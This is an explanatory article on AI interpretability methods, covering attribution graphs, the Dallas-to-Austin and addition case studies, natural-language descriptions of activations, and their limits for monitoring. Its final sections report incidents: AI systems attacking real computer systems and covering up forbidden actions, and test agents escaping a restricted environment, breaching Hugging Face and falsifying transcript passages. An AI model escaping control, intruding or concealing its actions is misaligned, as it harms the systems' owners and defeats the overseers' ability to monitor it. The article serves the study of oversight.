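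Suppose a real layer outputs 5.0 at some point, and two active learned features contribute 3.0 and 1.2. The error term is then the remaining 0.8. When these error terms are added everywhere, the substitute reproduces the model's output exactly.

The researchers call the result a local replacement model. Like LIME's linear formula, it is a simple model valid for one input, since its error terms and attention weights would be wrong on a different prompt. The researchers compare it to approximating a function near a single point. The error terms guarantee the exact match, so the match is not evidence that the substitute works the way the original does.

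With these numbers held fixed, the influence of one learned feature on another is simply the first feature's value multiplied by a constant weight. Suppose the feature for saying "Austin" receives 2.0 from "Texas", 1.5 from "say a capital", 0.4 from an error term and −0.3 from everything else. Its total input is the sum of these four numbers, 3.6. They are attributions, as in SHAP, but they explain one step inside the network instead of the whole path from prompt to answer.

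A program then draws an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active learned features, the error terms and the possible next tokens, and its arrows are the influences between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the program keeps only the nodes with the most influence on the answer. The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input the remaining graph accounts for. In one example, the score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. Researchers usually simplify the graph further by grouping learned features that play similar roles, such as three that respond to different uses of "digital".

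### From Dallas to Austin

In the companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to the Dallas prompt. In the graph, learned features for "Dallas" activate others for "Texas", while the word "capital" activates a group of features that promote the names of capitals. Both groups then activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a weaker direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

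To test this account, the researchers replaced the activity for "Texas" with activity for "California" in the original model while it processed the prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the new answer must have come from the change inside the model. This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, though a memorised link between Dallas and Austin may also help, as the direct path suggests.

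For other facts, the graph shows parallel paths. The test model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. One path ran from "plays" and "sport" and promoted sports in general. The other ran from Jordan's name, promoting basketball and suppressing football. Weakening either path greatly reduced the model's confidence in "basketball" but had much less effect on the other path.

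### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because researchers can check a learned feature on every sum of two numbers below 100. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, part of the network computes the last digit. One feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. Meanwhile, other parts estimate the size of the answer, one of them at roughly 92, and combining the estimates with the last digit gives 95.

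The researchers reversed the activity of the learned features for a number ending in 6, and the model confidently answered 98. The first digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as though the model had used the 9 twice. But when they reversed the features for the number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although using the 6 twice would give a last digit of 2. The interventions support the division into a last-digit path and a size path, but this account does not predict every answer.

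Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had already found independently, by studying neurons, that language models add by combining many rough rules of this kind, so the finding doesn't depend on Anthropic's substitute.

Even for addition, the researchers mislabelled some learned features when they relied on example texts. They thought the feature for "6 plus 9" detected sums ending in 5, and corrected the mistake only after looking at its values on all 10,000 sums. There is no complete list of examples for concepts like refusal or deception, so labels for those are probably less accurate.

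### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues reported in the companion study that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Published examples like Dallas are successes, and a prompt picked at random may not give the same insight.

Error terms are one reason for the failures. In a representative graph for the test model, Ameisen and colleagues could trace about 61% of the influence on the answer back to the prompt. The rest began in error terms, which have no label and no incoming arrows. In one case, Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software written in deliberately garbled spelling. Almost every node on the garbled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't find out how the model had recognised the request.

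The graphs also leave out inactive learned features, although their inactivity can help explain an answer. Haiku has a group of learned features that lead it to say it can't answer, and recognising a familiar name switches them off. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, one has to know why these features are inactive. The researchers worked this out by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but they first had to suspect that the name mattered.

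A larger substitute captures more of the computation but can also split it into features that are too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no learned feature that was active on all of them. The larger the substitute, the fewer prompts each feature covered. Grouping the features by hand restores the general concept, but it takes time, and another researcher might group them differently.

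A graph can mislead by being simpler than the model. When each layer had its own substitute, the graph for a prompt about capitals contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" steps. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to learned features in the first layer, which is easier to read. But the longer graph contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, and if the real model does this too, the shorter graph leaves it out.

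The researchers also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of changing the original model. For pairs of learned features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of switching off the earlier feature. One layer after a change, the responses of the local replacement model and the original had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. The differences then grew with every layer, and larger substitutes did slightly worse. Most of the published interventions are less demanding tests. They usually change a whole group of learned features, at the layers where the effect is greatest, and check only whether the result moves in the expected direction.

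### What fixed attention hides

Fixing the attention weights simplifies the arithmetic, but the graph can then show only what information moved from one word to another, not why it moved.

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a language model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model drew on that word because it came after "Aunt", the last word of the prompt. Researchers already understood this mechanism from work on much smaller models, so the newer method explains less here than the older one did.

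Multiple-choice questions leave gaps in the graph that are harder to fill in by hand. In one example, the user asked when the Second World War ended and gave the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered B. The graph traces this answer to a learned feature that is active on words following "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The researchers later found three learned features that were active on correct options and confirmed through interventions that these mattered, but they could only guess at the rest. Ameisen and colleagues describe the graphs as essentially useless in many such cases, where the important part of the computation is how the model selects which earlier parts of the text to attend to.

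### Tests and objections from other researchers

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) made the method available for popular open models. With its software library, *circuit-tracer*, outsiders can build a graph and then set a learned feature to any value to see how the output changes. This lets them test explanations like Anthropic's without access to Claude, although participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project.

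Some critics doubt that a substitute is the right thing to study. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) argues that breaking down a network's internal activity may reveal patterns in it but not the units the network computes with. A substitute that reproduces a layer's outputs can have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues concede that even a substitute with no error on its training text might have learned a different function from the layer's, and might fail on unusual prompts.

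Cammarata would avoid the problem by studying the network's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had compared the two approaches. When they set weak neuron values to zero, their substitutes beat neurons on every measure. Arora and colleagues later found that neurons could explain behaviour as concisely as the substitutes, but the two studies used different models and chose their neurons differently, so the question isn't settled.

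Descriptions of neurons have also become more useful for prediction. Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron and replaced its strong responses with values that another model predicted from the neuron's description alone. The predicted values repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Shone and Dunlap used a model's own neurons, with no trained substitute, to study "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

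Google DeepMind's interpretability team also questioned whether these methods were useful. In March 2025 it reported that simple linear classifiers detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on learned features. By December, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for work that addresses safety problems directly. It wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as carrying out long tasks as an agent. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet recognises when it is being tested, in which adding a simple direction to the model's activity worked better than more complex methods.

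### Turning internal activity into text

Other tools translate a model's internal activity into words. They don't trace how the model got from one step to the next, which is the main purpose of an attribution graph. But anyone can read their output, and researchers don't have to label millions of parts.

The simplest ones produce single words. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies the numbers at a middle layer by one fixed table to find which words they represent. The table is an average of slopes taken at many positions in a large collection of text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens mainly by sorting positions into clusters and discarding those that gave poor results. In preliminary tests, their version was better at finding intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning, such as "Texas" in the Dallas example.

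*LatentQA* trains a language model, the reader, to answer open-ended questions about another model's internal activity. The reader learns from examples whose answers researchers already know, for instance because they wrote the instructions the other model was following. These examples cover only what researchers can already check, so the reader has to generalise beyond them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need known answers. It starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy receives the list of numbers for a token and writes a short description. The other estimates the numbers from the description alone. Anthropic explains that training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to more accurate reconstructions.

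The researchers score the result by

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the numbers from their mean).

If the average squared distance is 1.0 and the reconstruction's error is 0.3, the score is 0.7. Trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so a few paragraphs of text can carry much, but not all, of the information.

Text can score well without being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train them on ordinary summaries of text and then penalise the writer for moving too far from that style.

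The researchers tested the descriptions on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 ended the second line with "rabbit". The description from the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second. An earlier attribution graph had found the same kind of planning in Claude Haiku. The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt the numbers from both versions and added the difference to the model's activity. When the change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

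The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The result is still useful evidence, since editing a description unrelated to the plan would be unlikely to produce these rhymes. The plan may also be spread over other words or layers that the edit did not touch.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activity suggested that it persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. They could check these examples directly, so the conclusion doesn't depend on trusting the descriptions.

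Many descriptions contain false details. If a text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king the text doesn't mention. The researchers found that the general theme was usually right, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Such mistakes are unsurprising given the training method, because naming the wrong king from the right dynasty may still help to rebuild the numbers.

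False claims about the prompt are easy to catch, but claims about what a model is thinking and hasn't written can't be checked against the text. For example, the descriptions sometimes indicate that Claude suspects it is being tested, even when it hasn't written this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such descriptions more often on tests than in real conversations, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. This pattern is good evidence that the tool detects something real, but it can't confirm any single description.

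### The change of priorities in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more of its effort into tools like these. In December 2026 Lindsey said one reason the team had moved away from complete accounts of mechanisms was a weakness in the usual way of monitoring models, which is to read their outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors have to rely more on a model's internal activity when it writes down less of its reasoning.

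The team also has more incidents to explain. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Describing a model's activity at the moment it acted can suggest a cause within hours or days, while a complete account of the network might take years.

Investigators don't always have that option. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) examined the reports on a July breach in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had successfully falsified some passages. The written reasoning was still useful. OpenAI concluded that its usual monitor, which reads that reasoning,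 would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

Anthropic already bases monitors for its deployed models on tools that turn activity into text. Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence, and their errors are more dangerous in monitoring than in research. An investigator can check a false alarm against the transcript or the training data, as the researchers did with the Russian answers, but a description that leaves out a harmful plan raises no alarm to prompt a check.
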